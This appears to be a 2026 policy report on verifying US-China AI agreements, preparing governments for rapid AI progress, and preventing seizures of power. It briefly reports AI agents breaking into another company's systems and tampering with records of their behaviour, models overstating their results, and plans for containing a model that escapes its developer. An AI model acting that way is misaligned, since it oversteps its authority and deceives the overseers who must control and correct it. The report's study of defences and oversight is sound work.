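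A country that cheated would secretly disable the switch on its own chips, then destroy its rival's chips. Both sides could also lose a large part of their economies because of a false alarm. Governments could reduce that danger by switching chips off temporarily and waiting several days before destroying them, though the wait would give a cheating country more time to tamper with the switches. If neither side trusted the switches, limiting the number of chips would be safer.

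### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow its development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. Such suspicions could lead either government to mistake a sincere offer to slow down for a trick.

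After the visit, both governments published nearly identical commitments to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House used Trump's term "super intelligence" and said the next exchange would be "by" November, while the Chinese statement used "AI" and said "in" November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as saying there were "no specific new AI developments".

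Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but Trump gave few details. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI.

| Subject | What the two governments announced | What they left open |
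|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | Both announced it in writing | What it could decide |
| Incident channel, September | Both announced it in writing | What counts as an incident and how soon to report one |
| Guardrails, November | An agreement to set minimum guardrails | What the guardrails are |
| Military decisions, November | Bessent described an agreement in a television interview | Which decisions, and what a human must do |
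| Limits on training, compute or capability | Nothing | Everything |

In describing the military agreement, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The first version might rule out air defences that fire automatically, while the second probably would not. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. A government could evade it by having an officer approve every recommendation from an AI system without examining any.

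Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that competition for AI supremacy would not affect the military agreement. That is plausible because the agreement does not weaken either country's position in the race, but a joint slowdown would require much greater sacrifices.

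The incident channel could be useful sooner. If AI agents in an American laboratory broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Chinese officials might think it was a deliberate attack. An early call could prevent retaliation, although a government could also use the channel to blame a real attack on a malfunctioning model. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could agree there on what counts as an incident, how quickly to report it and what evidence to share, without first settling how fast AI should advance.

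## How countries could check each other's compliance

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying, because a country that obeyed alone would fall behind. Checking such an agreement, which specialists call verification, means answering four questions:

1. How many AI chips exist?
2. Where are they?
3. What are they running?
4. Is anyone doing forbidden research elsewhere?

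A country that wants to cheat will exploit whatever its rival is worst at checking. Excellent monitoring of known data centres is therefore of little use if nobody can find undeclared compute, meaning AI chips or data centres hidden from an agreement or outside it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for checking AI agreements and found that the proposals focus more on known facilities than on hidden ones.

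### Counting and locating the chips

New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Under a chip registry, inspectors at the factories would record each chip's serial number, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of chips to check the records. Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too, and China's claim to Taiwan would complicate any arrangement at TSMC.

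Existing chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates that put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They attribute another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Researchers had matched only 15% of all the chips to specific buildings, partly because they looked only for large sites.

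Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. One image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed every one below it. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records help only a little, because a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill can also draw 10 megawatts around the clock.

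Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes inspectors counting the chips and installing cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart consider tracking chips from the factory more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

### Finding out what the chips are running

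A data centre's owner would declare the work its chips did, and inspectors would check the declaration. The owner would not want a rival to see its models, code or customers' data, so most proposals try to let inspectors confirm the declaration without seeing that information.

Inspectors could monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that computes a hash (an identifying code) for everything that passes through them. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later, they can pick some at random and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hashes and checks that they match. The owner can watch the line that carries the hashes to make sure that nothing else leaves with them. Neither country has to trust a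 processor that the other one made.

Random checks work well because cheating on a useful scale leaves many false records. If a fraction *f* of the records are false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If an owner falsified one record in a thousand, inspectors who checked 3,200 records would have a 96% chance of detecting it, however many records there were. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors could rerun enough samples of inference with tens to hundreds of ordinary processors. Reruns used to be awkward because different hardware rounds numbers slightly differently. The paper's method reproduces the rounding exactly, so it also helps to identify the hardware and software the owner used.

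Countries could also restrict what chips can do. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the same model, whereas inference, such as answering a customer's question, can run on a small group. MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would therefore let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, leaving the hardware suitable for inference but not for large training runs. However, this would not prevent developers from generating training data or running AI systems that do research, because both are inference and neither needs fast connections across the whole data centre.

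With hardware attestation, a secure chip would sign a digital certificate stating which program and data produced a result, using a secret key that the chip's owner could not read. This would give inspectors the most precise evidence, but only if nobody could tamper with the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips would cost about $120 billion.

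### Six layers of verification

Because every method can fail, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six layers that work largely independently. The layers that use network monitors or physical sensors rely on chip registration for the number and location of chips. Satellite images, cameras and financial audits would supplement the six layers.

| Layer | Questions it helps to answer | Readiness | What a rival could learn |
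|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | What known chips are running; chips that stop working without a licence could also make hidden ones useless | Chipmakers sell basic versions, but attackers have repeatedly defeated them | Only the certificate if the chip is secure; models and code if it is not |
| Network monitors | What known chips are running | Early pilots; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Hashes and test results, or much more if someone builds a spying function into the device |
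| Physical sensors, such as power meters, with reruns of declared work | Whether known chips are doing undeclared work | Researchers still have to solve technical problems | Patterns of power use, and test results |
| Whistleblowers | All four | Countries could begin with little preparation | Trade secrets, if a report goes beyond the violation |
| Interviews with staff | All four | Countries could begin with little preparation | Trade secrets, if the questions stray |
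| National intelligence | All four | Already in use | Anything the spies can obtain |

The technical layers in the table can give precise information about known chips, but most are not ready. Countries could use the three human layers almost immediately, and these can also expose hidden chips. But nobody knows how reliable they would be against a government determined to keep a secret.

Engineers began testing some of the hardware in 2026. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot of network monitors and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, but gives no results. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which is valuable because both companies have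 an interest in the technology working. Success on a single rack would not show that the technology works in a frontier data centre, which can contain hundreds of thousands of chips. Cankaya and colleagues' device is intended for sites with at least 100,000 chips, but in June 2026 it was still a design.

### A country that hides 5% of its chips

Suppose that China joined an agreement, declared 95% of its AI chips and hid the other 5%. The following calculation makes five assumptions:

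- China owns 1.12 million AI chips, the number that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to it, so it hides 56,000.
- Each chip is as fast as an H100, which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second.
- The hidden chips all work on one model and reach 40% of their top speed.
- China has enough power and cooling for them, and training methods as good as anyone's.
- It adds no more hidden chips.

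Together the chips would perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second. The time needed for a training run then depends on its size:

| Size of run, in operations | Where this number appears | Time on the hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Limit in MIRI's draft agreement | 12 hours |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Threshold that Anthropic has proposed for US law | 5 days |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Threshold in the California and New York laws | 7 weeks |
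| 10<sup>27</sup> | Limit in two other proposals for an international agreement | 17 months |

Seven weeks on the hidden chips would provide enough compute to train a model like most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Developing the methods would take additional experiments. But if the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, training a model with the same capability two years later would take less than a week. China could also use the chips to run an existing model for AI research, without training a new one.

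If China housed all the chips at one site, the site would draw about 56 megawatts, and a rival would probably spot it by satellite unless China disguised it. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country could conceal a site of this size, though they consider 100,000 chips difficult to hide. China could also split the chips among six sites of about 9,300 chips each. Each site would then draw less than the 10 megawatts at which satellite detection becomes reliable, but the chips would have to exchange updates over slower connections. If this halved the chips' speed, the seven-week run would take 15 weeks.

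Chip registration would give inspectors their best chance of detecting hidden chips. With the manufacturers' complete list of serial numbers, they could pick chips at random and ask to see them. By the same formula as before, 59 checks would give a 95% chance of picking at least one hidden chip. China's failure to produce that chip would itself be evidence, so inspectors would not need to find the secret site. China might claim that the missing chips had burned out, so the register would also have to cover disposal. The method fails if the hidden chips were never on the list, for example because smugglers supplied them or a factory made them before inspectors arrived.

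Whistleblowers would be the next best hope of detecting a secret project. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4. If a secret project needed that many people and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. If AI did most of the work and 20 people were enough, the chance would fall to 18%. The 1% is invented, and people under close state surveillance might be much less willing to talk. But the builders and electricians who prepared the sites would also know something they could report. Monitors in declared data centres would detect the project only if it used those data centres.

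A country with ten million chips could cheat faster but would have more to hide. If it hid five per cent of them, those 500,000 chips could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in six days, but they would draw about 500 megawatts and have nearly half the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list. Hiding the same percentage is therefore much harder for the country with more compute, currently the United States.

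### Why research is harder to verify

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban like the one in MIRI's draft. The main difficulty is that useful experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study of the techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had created about half of them with less than eight H100s' worth of computing power, or roughly 10<sup>21</sup> operations. Eight H100s could do that much in under four days, and Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. The research may also produce only an idea and a few lines of code, which leave no physical trace.

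The 56,000 hidden chips in the example could run 7,000 such experiments at once, so a cheating country might find them more useful for secret experiments than for training one large model.

Secret research would still face obstacles. Many techniques that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a serious project would eventually need more chips. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier. A legal ban would discourage many of them, and he guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. That guess depends heavily on whether people expect governments to enforce the ban.

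Scher lists 28 possible measures. For secret projects, he thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be most effective. Governments could pay for good information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives people who report financial wrongdoing 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated systems that search code and inference records for signs of forbidden work. Inspectors could also examine the training code used in monitored data centres for undisclosed methods. This would catch researchers who developed an idea in secret and then needed a large data centre to exploit it, but it would miss a government with enough hidden chips.

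Automating research makes a research ban harder to verify, because it reduces the number of potential whistleblowers and lets a secret project copy an AI system to a hidden site instead of recruiting a research team. Governments could monitor AI systems doing research more closely than human researchers without violating anyone's privacy, but only where they knew the systems were running. Scher warns that governments could also use monitoring powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. He is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban, so an agreement should not depend on complete compliance with one, even if a ban would slow most researchers down.

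### Settling disputes about the evidence

Officials have to interpret the evidence that sensors and inspectors supply. A data centre might use more power than its declared work requires because its owner is hiding a training run or because its cooling system is faulty. Officials may be too quick to accept the innocent explanation if they have staked their careers on the agreement, or to reject it if they want to race.

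More monitoring would not solve this problem and could make it worse. If inspectors monitored 1,000 data centres, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month, they would get about ten false alarms a month. Even if one site was cheating, most alarms would be false. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but officials who got used to dismissing alarms might miss a real violation.

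Arms-control treaties have the same difficulty, and some have used standing commissions where experts from both sides discuss suspicious findings. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation and then, if necessary, investigate the suspect site more intensively. They could then request information that the agreement normally protects. In an extreme case, they could demand that the country switch off the suspect data centre while they investigate. The US and China could ask the first questions through the incident channel described in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), although they have not said that it covers suspected violations.

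Each step needs a deadline. In the example, the hidden chips would finish a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in seven weeks, so a three-month inquiry would end after the model had been trained. Inspectors would also need the right to search undeclared sites, because switching off a known data centre doesn't stop a hidden one. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries demand a short-notice inspection of any site in a member state, and the host cannot refuse. Scher notes that no country has used this right. Governments may fear being embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, or facing a similar demand in return. Regular inspections of randomly chosen sites would make each visit seem less like an accusation.

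A panel with equal numbers of Americans and Chinese could deadlock over every serious case. Members from other countries would break ties, but would depend on the two rivals for much of their intelligence. It would help if the panel only established the facts and left the penalty to governments, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it reports apparent violations. The agreement could also treat a refusal to admit inspectors to a building as a violation, so that the panel would not have to prove what was inside. These measures would make a bad-faith denial easier for other countries to recognise, though they would not force a government to accept a finding it disliked.

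A company might also cheat without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations by their own companies. Prompt reporting would suggest the government was not involved, while failure to report a violation it should have noticed would count against it.

### How long preparation would take

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) estimate that countries could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort, though their summary of what would become possible assumes five years. They judged such rules unverifiable when the report appeared in July 2025. Their plan requires monitoring equipment in data centres and at least one data centre that both countries have inspected and trust, where they could test secret models and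 release only the results.

Harack and colleagues based this estimate on the assumptions that developers could train models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms would improve quickly. These assumptions are sensibly cautious, but the estimate still depends on a serious effort, and there was little sign of one. Baker and colleagues identified grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one leading approach to verification hardware, and a further $2 million to $10 million that a funder announced in 2025 for related hardware. These sums are tiny compared with what technology companies spend on data centres. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers, still found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more testing.

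Five years from now is late 2031, more than three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Countries that wanted an agreement sooner would have to choose rules that inspectors could check with simpler methods. The easiest rule to check would be a cap on the number of AI chips each country may own, because inspectors would have to search for hidden chips but would not need to know what the chips were running.

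The promise that Trump and Xi reportedly made in November, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues think that even five years of work would allow only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons, because armed forces will not let a rival inspect them closely.

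## Preparing governments and society to respond faster

Countries may need years to develop ways to verify compliance with an AI agreement, so governments could face rapid AI progress before they can slow it together. They can prepare to respond to warnings faster. Faster responses would help even if a slowdown worked, because slower progress would still bring new dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions, but most proposals combine the two.

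Some preparation, such as training people to test AI models or repairing an outdated benefits system, is useful even if AI progress stalls. Other measures, such as stopping work in data centres or supporting millions of people who have lost their jobs, would be too costly or intrusive in normal times. Governments can plan these measures now and bring them into force only when a trigger is met.

### Building capacity without restricting

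*Radical Optionality*, an essay by two LawAI researchers (Winter and Bullock, 2026), argues that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI but avoid restricting it yet. The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. AI could cause a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
3. Its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable.
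4. Governments need years to build the capacity for competent oversight.

Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to collect information from developers, protect whistleblowers, test models, set security standards and hire experts. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector specialists whom the US government could call on in an emergency. Taxpayers would pay most of the cost, and developers could continue much as before.

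Winter and Bullock's plan is radical because of how much they would spend. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would still be worth its cost because so much is at stake. This reasoning is too loose to guide a budget, because it would justify almost any measure. Skilled people are also scarcer than money, and an expert who joins one government office is not available to another.

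Their case for flexible rules is better. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its R1 reasoning model. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold, whereas a regulator could have updated it much faster. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

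### Whether the options stay open

Governments and society can lose some options by waiting to prepare. For example, developers cannot recall model weights that have been published or stolen. AI companies may also become harder to regulate as their revenue and political influence grow.

Skills fade without practice. Winter and Bullock argue that agencies should start collecting information now so that they learn to handle it before an emergency. The same applies to restrictions. An agency that has never stopped a model will probably make mistakes the first time, so it should at least rehearse with developers, for example by ordering a one-hour pause on a small amount of work.

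Winter and Bullock deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their plan, because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how officials could abuse them. This leaves a gap, since a government with good information but no legal power to act must wait for Congress or stretch an old law, as it did with export controls in June. They do support rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Congress could close much of the gap by passing such rules in advance, with limits on their use.

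Amodei wrote in June 2026 that measures to preserve optionality, which Anthropic had supported, were "not enough". He had favoured transparency while the risks were unclear, because rules written too early might target the wrong things. He thought Claude Mythos's hacking ability had made the danger clear enough for binding regulation. Winter and Bullock do not specify how much evidence would justify a restriction, so they could accept his reasoning and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. The lack of a threshold also means a government can keep preparing indefinitely.

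### Emergency plans and war games

Chan and colleagues, whose authors include Winter, recommend emergency plans for a loss of control over AI, geopolitical instability and severe effects on jobs. They also want governments to work out with data centre operators how to pause particular research workloads. A basic set of plans might divide the work like this:

| Emergency | Prepare now | Do after a trigger |
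|---|---|---|
| A model escapes its developer's control | Decide who can order a shutdown, and keep logs where the model cannot change them | Stop the affected work and search for copies elsewhere |
| AI-assisted attack on essential services | Fix known flaws and practise operating by hand | Disconnect affected systems and send in reserve specialists |
| Engineered pandemic | Build vaccine factories and store protective equipment | Start production and distribute supplies |
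| Sudden job losses | Improve employment statistics and benefit systems | Increase benefits and extend them for longer |

The plan for an escaped model needs particular care because responders cannot assume that their own computers are trustworthy. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their behaviour during the attack on Hugging Face. Officials would need a communication channel that the model could not read, and contacts at companies that might be running copies without knowing it. OpenAI's April paper on industrial policy includes "model-containment playbooks", according to Hybrid Horizons' *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You*. A playbook that only the developer could follow would be of little use once the model had left the developer's data centres.

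War games can show whether people are able to carry out such plans. In one, Intelligence Rising, players run rival governments and AI companies. In 2024, after 43 games, its facilitators reported that AI races were destabilising, that players reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust, and that cybersecurity was critical. These results partly reflect the designers' rules, so they are poor evidence of how likely each outcome is.

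Exercises are good at finding practical problems. In 2019 the US health department rehearsed a flu pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which exposed shortages of money and supplies and confusion about who was in charge. Covid arrived a few months later, before the government had fixed these problems. An AI exercise would be more useful if each problem it revealed were assigned to an official with a deadline for fixing it.

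### AI inside government

Chan and colleagues also recommend using AI in policymaking. A model could sort thousands of public comments on a proposed rule, find conflicts with existing law or compare a developer's safety report with its logs. This could reduce weeks of reading to days without shortening the public comment period. Winter and Bullock note that agencies can also act faster by skipping public comment, but the public then loses a way to influence the rule.

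Some decisions take time because people need to deliberate. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) considers a constitutional convention of 1,000 people, drawn from countries in proportion to their population, to decide how to handle an intelligence explosion. Its first round would last a year, during which AI time horizons would grow about tenfold at METR's rate. AI could brief the delegates, but the convention would lose its purpose if AI made their decisions. Making institutions faster therefore cannot fully replace slowing AI development.

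Government use of AI also creates risks. Models can overstate their results, as Epoch AI found when it asked them to invent a training method. A regulator that relies on one company's model may find it hard to punish that company, and could lose access to the model in a dispute. Agencies could reduce these risks by checking important work with models from several developers and keeping enough expert staff to work without them.

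Faster enforcement could also overwhelm defendants. If an agency used AI to bring a thousand complex cases in a week, those without similar help would struggle to respond. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

### Early access for defenders

Developers can give defenders time to prepare by letting them use a powerful model before attackers have anything similar. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. They included Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, according to TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*. By June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more places, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software.

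Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI favoured broader access. In August, *The Defender's Window* (Brockman), by OpenAI's president, gave a name to the time in which defenders can use AI to repair their systems before attackers use similar models to break in. This window may be short, because Brockman says freely downloadable models are only a few months behind the most advanced ones in hacking ability. When he asked ChatGPT to examine his personal website, it found 13 weaknesses in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. But a simple website is easier to repair than the systems of a water company, which has to keep its service running during repairs.

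Finding software flaws is often faster than fixing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws found through Project Glasswing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details (Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic explains that developers conventionally wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, so that users have time to update.

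Attackers can now act well within that period. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe an attacker who used a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management software four days after two flaws in it were disclosed. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, using a cheap model that anyone could download. Even if a patch comes out on the day of disclosure, an organisation that updates once a month has only about a one-in-eight chance of installing it within four days. Coker (2026), in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, reports a Symantec researcher's advice to assume that attackers will exploit flaws and to move beyond patching. Moving beyond patching means limiting the damage from a break-in, for example by separating an organisation's networks.

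Half the victims of the print-software attack were schools, which are unlikely to be among the first to receive a restricted model. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) partly addresses this problem with $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help. The company aims to provide this support over six months, giving priority to poorly resourced organisations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. The offer also promotes OpenAI's products, although Brockman recommends considering competitors' tools too.

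Early access also requires developers to recognise a dangerous ability in time. Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world hacking skills. According to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*, the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks a few weeks earlier, though nothing shows that the two were connected.

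### Why biology is harder to defend

In software, AI can speed up both attack and defence. A model that finds a flaw can also write and test a patch, which can reach millions of computers over the internet within hours. In biology, even if AI designs a vaccine quickly, factories still have to make it and clinics still have to administer it.

The harm from delaying a vaccine can be calculated in the same way as the harm from delaying a restriction on AI. If infections double every five days, a vaccine takes 100 days to deploy and nothing else slows the outbreak, infections grow about a millionfold. If AI saves ten days of design work, they grow about 260,000-fold, a quarter as much. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid contact, but the example shows why faster design alone is not enough. Saving ten days in manufacturing the vaccine or giving it to people would help just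 as much.

AI could shorten some drug testing. Amodei says a drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of a drug's toxicity or best dose. Agencies could then adopt reliable methods quickly, but they would still have to guard against approving a harmful treatment to save time.

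Governments can also make an attack harder to carry out. OpenAI endorsed a California bill, AB 1864, that would require gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis equipment to follow federal screening standards (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Screening could stop an attacker who has an AI-generated design but cannot make the DNA, unless they can get it from another source.

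Amodei thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than hacking, because attackers have a strong advantage and the damage could be much greater. Early access therefore offers less protection against biological weapons. This strengthens the case for keeping dangerous biological abilities out of public models until the physical defences are ready.

### Preventing a seizure of power

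The same systems that help a government act quickly could help an official seize power. Coups today depend on many people's cooperation, and subordinates can refuse. Forethought warns that officials could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow orders without question. It also warns that a small group at an AI company could gain a large enough technological lead to overthrow a government.

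To protect against company insiders, Forethought recommends strict limits on who can access a model's weights and a review of the code used to train it. These measures would make it harder for a few employees to create a model that was secretly loyal to them. Forethought also suggests government oversight, which could go as far as nationalisation. But nationalisation would increase the danger from officials. Amodei wants checks on both insiders and officials, including more separation of powers within AI companies than private businesses normally have.

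Proposals to restrain officials include:

- **Controls on weapons.** Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. For those used against foreign enemies, he suggests that a court or legal review panel could have an off switch.
- **AI that follows the law.** Winter and Bullock would test how reliably a system refuses illegal orders, and prohibit officials from using those that perform badly.
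- **Outside audits.** Forethought suggests letting opposition parties or allied countries inspect AI systems used by the government, armed forces and police.
- **Access for citizens.** Chan and colleagues want civil society to have AI capable of detecting and documenting unlawful government conduct.

A law-following AI system is least dependable when people disagree about what the law requires. The leader of a coup would probably claim to be acting legally, and a court might not rule for months. A system that refused every disputed order could be useless in a real emergency, but if it obeyed until a court intervened, the coup might already have succeeded. Developers could reduce the danger by training the system to refuse irreversible actions against citizens while authority is in dispute.

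This protection would be worthless if one official could order the system retrained, so changing its rules should require approval from more than one institution. Legislators also have to create these safeguards before AI replaces the people who might refuse an illegal order.

### Economic support that starts automatically

Job losses could also outpace legislation. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers what the company calls "early and exploratory" ideas, including a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour week. The idea most directly tied to speed is a safety net that expands when disruption crosses a preset threshold, as described in eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. If unemployment rose by half a percentage point a month, it would go from 5% to 10% in ten months, and Congress can easily take longer than that to pass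 a bill.

The economic framework published with Amodei's June essay also links support to unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Any level | Better statistics, more analysts and modernised benefit systems |
| About 5% | Training grants, incentives to keep workers, and wage insurance, which compensates people who take lower-paid jobs |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, help for affected industries and incentives to spread out job losses |
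| Unprecedented | Long-term income support, possibly through a basic income or shared ownership of companies |

The measures in the top row are worth taking now because the others depend on them. A government cannot respond to job losses it has not measured, and Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) notes that official statistics were designed for slower-moving economies. Similarly, a benefit increase is little help if an old computer system cannot pay it.

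A trigger should use total unemployment, not only unemployment caused by AI. Economists could spend months arguing about the cause while people who have lost their jobs need help immediately. But unemployment figures can miss serious harm, because people may keep working for lower pay or give up looking for work. The framework therefore recommends watching wages and labour force participation too.

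### Whether preparation replaces binding rules

Critics suspect that companies offer such plans to avoid regulation. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that OpenAI's industrial policy ideas would require a major political effort, and described the paper as communications work "to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said most of the ideas were old and came without mechanisms for achieving them. Goldman (2026) quotes both in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a*.

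The company's political activity made the criticism more persuasive. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI welcomed some of the paper's ideas on auditing and incident reports. But he pointed out that Leading the Future, a political group whose biggest donor was Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

In September, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support. These actions are OpenAI's strongest rebuttal to the claim that it offers only voluntary measures. It is still unclear how strict the rules would be, since OpenAI's own blueprint would not let government testers veto a release.

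Winter and Bullock instead think that people who want stricter regulation should support capacity-building anyway, because it is easier to pass. Strict rules would also need inspectors, evidence and secure ways to share information. That is a good reason to start preparing now, but preparation can still become an excuse to delay the rules. A legislature could prevent this by putting the restriction, the condition that triggers it and the money to enforce it in the same law.
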